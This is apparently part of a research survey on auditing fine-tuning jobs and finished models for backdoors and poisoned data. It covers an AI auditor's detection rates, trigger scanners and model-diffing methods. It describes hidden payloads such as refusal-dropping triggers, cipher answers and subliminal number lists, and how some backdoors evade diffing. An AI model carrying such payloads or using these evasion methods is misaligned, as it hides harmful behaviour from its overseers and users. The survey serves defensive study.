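Egler and colleagues built an auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, that examines a dataset together with the model trained on it. The agent can read rows, ask for summaries of the whole dataset, and send the same request to the model before and after fine-tuning. It can also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapt those requests to patterns it found in the data, and write code. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

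The eight harmful jobs covered most types of hidden payload in the research literature. Two taught the model to drop its refusals when given a particular standing instruction, and two taught it to answer harmful requests in code. One hid a small amount of harmful training data (1%) among ordinary conversations. One used the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, and another made the same behaviour depend on a trigger. The last used number lists written by a misaligned model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no rows in most of these datasets.

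The table shows the share of harmful audits that the agent flagged, broken down by its tools and by how many false alarms the threshold allowed.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
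| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. Many of the harmful models behave well unless a request follows the pattern they were trained on, and an auditor who hasn't seen the data has little chance of guessing that pattern. With the data, the agent could work out what to try. In one audit, it learned a cipher from three rows and used it to send a harmful request to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the agent find the job in which only 1% of the data was harmful, since a sample of a few rows would usually contain no harmful ones.

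The number lists were the hardest to detect. When the agent did flag them, it was right to suspect the model, but often because it had misread the data, mistaking the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

The 56.2% figure depends heavily on the threshold. When the threshold allowed no false alarms instead of one, the same agent caught 6.2%. Without the ability to run code, it caught 4.2% at the 1% false-alarm rate but nearly 60% at the 5% rate. Running code seems unlikely to explain the 52-point difference at the 1% rate. It is more likely that one or two harmless audits with very high scores moved the threshold. The agent that had the data, questions and adapted requests, but no summaries or code, looks more dependable because its detection rate stayed between 45% and 58% in all three columns.

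The harmless jobs were also difficult. They used Alpaca, questions linking proteins to diseases, text in Kashmiri, a set of rated helpful answers, and the insecure code written for teaching. The agent often gave the protein job a high score because it classified the data as containing false medical information. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely useful or coherent. Earlier experiments had found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. Some of these alarms were therefore false only in the sense that nobody had planned the harm. A firm trying to catch attackers would count them as mistakes, though they would probably be useful to one that wants a safe model.

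Combining audits reduced the false alarms. The researchers had ten copies of the agent audit the same job, using only the data and the ability to question the models. Another agent then read their reports and investigated further. This arrangement caught 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The combined audit also costs at least ten times as much as a single one.

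This kind of audit is relevant to all three premises. The agent isn't told what the data is for, so a stated purpose can't shape its expectations, although the file name could contain a hint. It can catch poisoned data that looks right by testing what the model learned from it. But the agent still has to notice a clue in the rows, which is why it had so much trouble with number lists.

### How many alarms would be right

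A fine-tuning service would audit far more harmless jobs than harmful ones. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious and the service audits 10,000 jobs at the rates above. It would catch about 6 of the 10 malicious jobs and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of jobs that are malicious, H is the detection rate, and F is the false-alarm rate. Improving detection helps little. Even if the agent caught every malicious job, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the current detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800.

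The real false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the low end, roughly two-thirds of the alarms in this example would be right, and at the high end only about 1%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five different jobs. A service would learn more from auditing a few hundred different harmless jobs than from auditing the same five again.

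An alarm that is right 5% of the time is still useful, because a flagged job has about a one in 19 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 1,000 for jobs overall. That justifies a closer look, but it is too weak a reason to ban a customer. The service would also have to keep reviewing flagged jobs carefully after many false alarms in a row, and experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that people find this hard.

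The 56.2% is an average over eight types of attack, and the example assumes attackers use each type equally often. An attacker who knew which type the agent was worst at detecting would presumably choose that one.

### Scanning a finished model for triggers

Someone who downloads a model may be unable to audit its training data because they never see it. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for this situation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is designed to work from the model's files alone, without knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

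The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger. It then picks out recurring pieces of text and tests each one as a possible trigger.

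A real trigger affects the model in several measurable ways. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the request, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given becomes much less likely. The scanner ranks candidate triggers by these signs, then checks whether the top ten change the model's behaviour. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the payload.

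The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models whose payload was insecure code, which is harder because the output varies. In one of the five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The result on clean models is encouraging but imprecise, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

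The last step is less general than the rest of the method. To decide whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour, the researchers measured either how similar the answers became to each other or how much vulnerable code they contained. Both measures might miss a backdoor that makes a model insert a company's name, so a defender would need another one. The scanner would also have no separate cue to recover in an attack like PoisonForge, where the cue is the task itself.

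Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner requires no training, so it is practical for checking many models in a public repository, but it can't check a model that users can access only through a company's service.

The scanner depends heavily on memorisation, and some backdoored models show little of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorised poison. Their own method strengthened those signs, so the two may work better together.

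### Comparing the model before and after training

A firm that fine-tunes its own model has both the original and the result, so it can compare them to find what training changed without deciding in advance what to test. Researchers call this model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that such a comparison might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release.

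One simple version uses text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts to both models and calculated:

δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

Researchers translated δ into the words it made more likely, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate what the training had taught. An AI agent used the results to guess what the training data was about. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without δ identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

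One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent identified this from δ alone, without querying the model. This is the clearest case of a check working on harmful data that looks right, because nobody could have found the preference by reading the numbers. The data in *Phantom Transfer* passed every data-level screen its researchers tried, which is a reason to want checks of this kind.

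The method's weakness is that all 33 models were narrowly trained. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. A dataset with a real cover task is already a mixture, and in PoisonForge only about 1% of the rows were poisoned. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would find a hidden payload.

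Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same backdoored models. One backdoor, for example, made the model bring up whales whenever someone asked about classical music. Their best method doesn't run the models on any text. It subtracts the original weights from the new ones and splits the difference into its main directions:

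ΔW = W(after) − W(before) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern the changed part of the model responds to, uᵢ is what that part adds to the model's activations in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method translates the strongest uᵢ into words. In 11 of 12 tests, at least one of the first ten words revealed the backdoor.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that uses only the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models to rank the words that fine-tuning made more likely across ordinary text. It can find a training aim hidden among normal-looking data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found it as good as any other method on ordinary backdoors. It did much worse on backdoored models trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. The weight comparison still worked on those models, but other changes could hide a backdoor from it. None of the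 methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their score is "not a detector". They knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to decide what was suspicious in a ranked list for every layer of the model. They also trained comparison models on the same requests, triggers included, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for triggers ranked them just as high in these harmless models, so a high rank can mean that a model learned to recognise a phrase without having a backdoor.

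A comparison can also miss a change that rarely affects a model's answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Two methods compared its answers with the original model's on 1,000 ordinary requests, and both missed the assumption because it hardly ever affected the answers. They correctly detected that the new answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect of the training. Someone investigating a real dataset could easily stop after finding such a side effect.

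Firms that download a finished model may not have the exact original to compare it with. Haselhorst and colleagues get around this by taking a public model they trust and training it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday requests. Those requests are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of requests and looks for the ones where their activations differ most:

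score(x) = Σ ‖h(imitation, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

The sum runs over the model's layers. Requests related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. For instance, a model with a backdoor for people obsessed with Harry Potter also reacted unusually to other requests about the books.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of requests this way for eight backdoored models. They scored each ranking by how many of the most relevant groups appeared in the top ten, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. They may be somewhat too high because the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

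The imitation takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run for each suspect. Comparing weights takes much less, since the most demanding step, preparing the tool that turns directions into words, only has to happen once for each original model. With either method, most of the effort goes into having someone interpret the results. If the comparison for the billing dataset put one company's name at the top of the list, the customer could ask the vendor about that company before putting the model to work.
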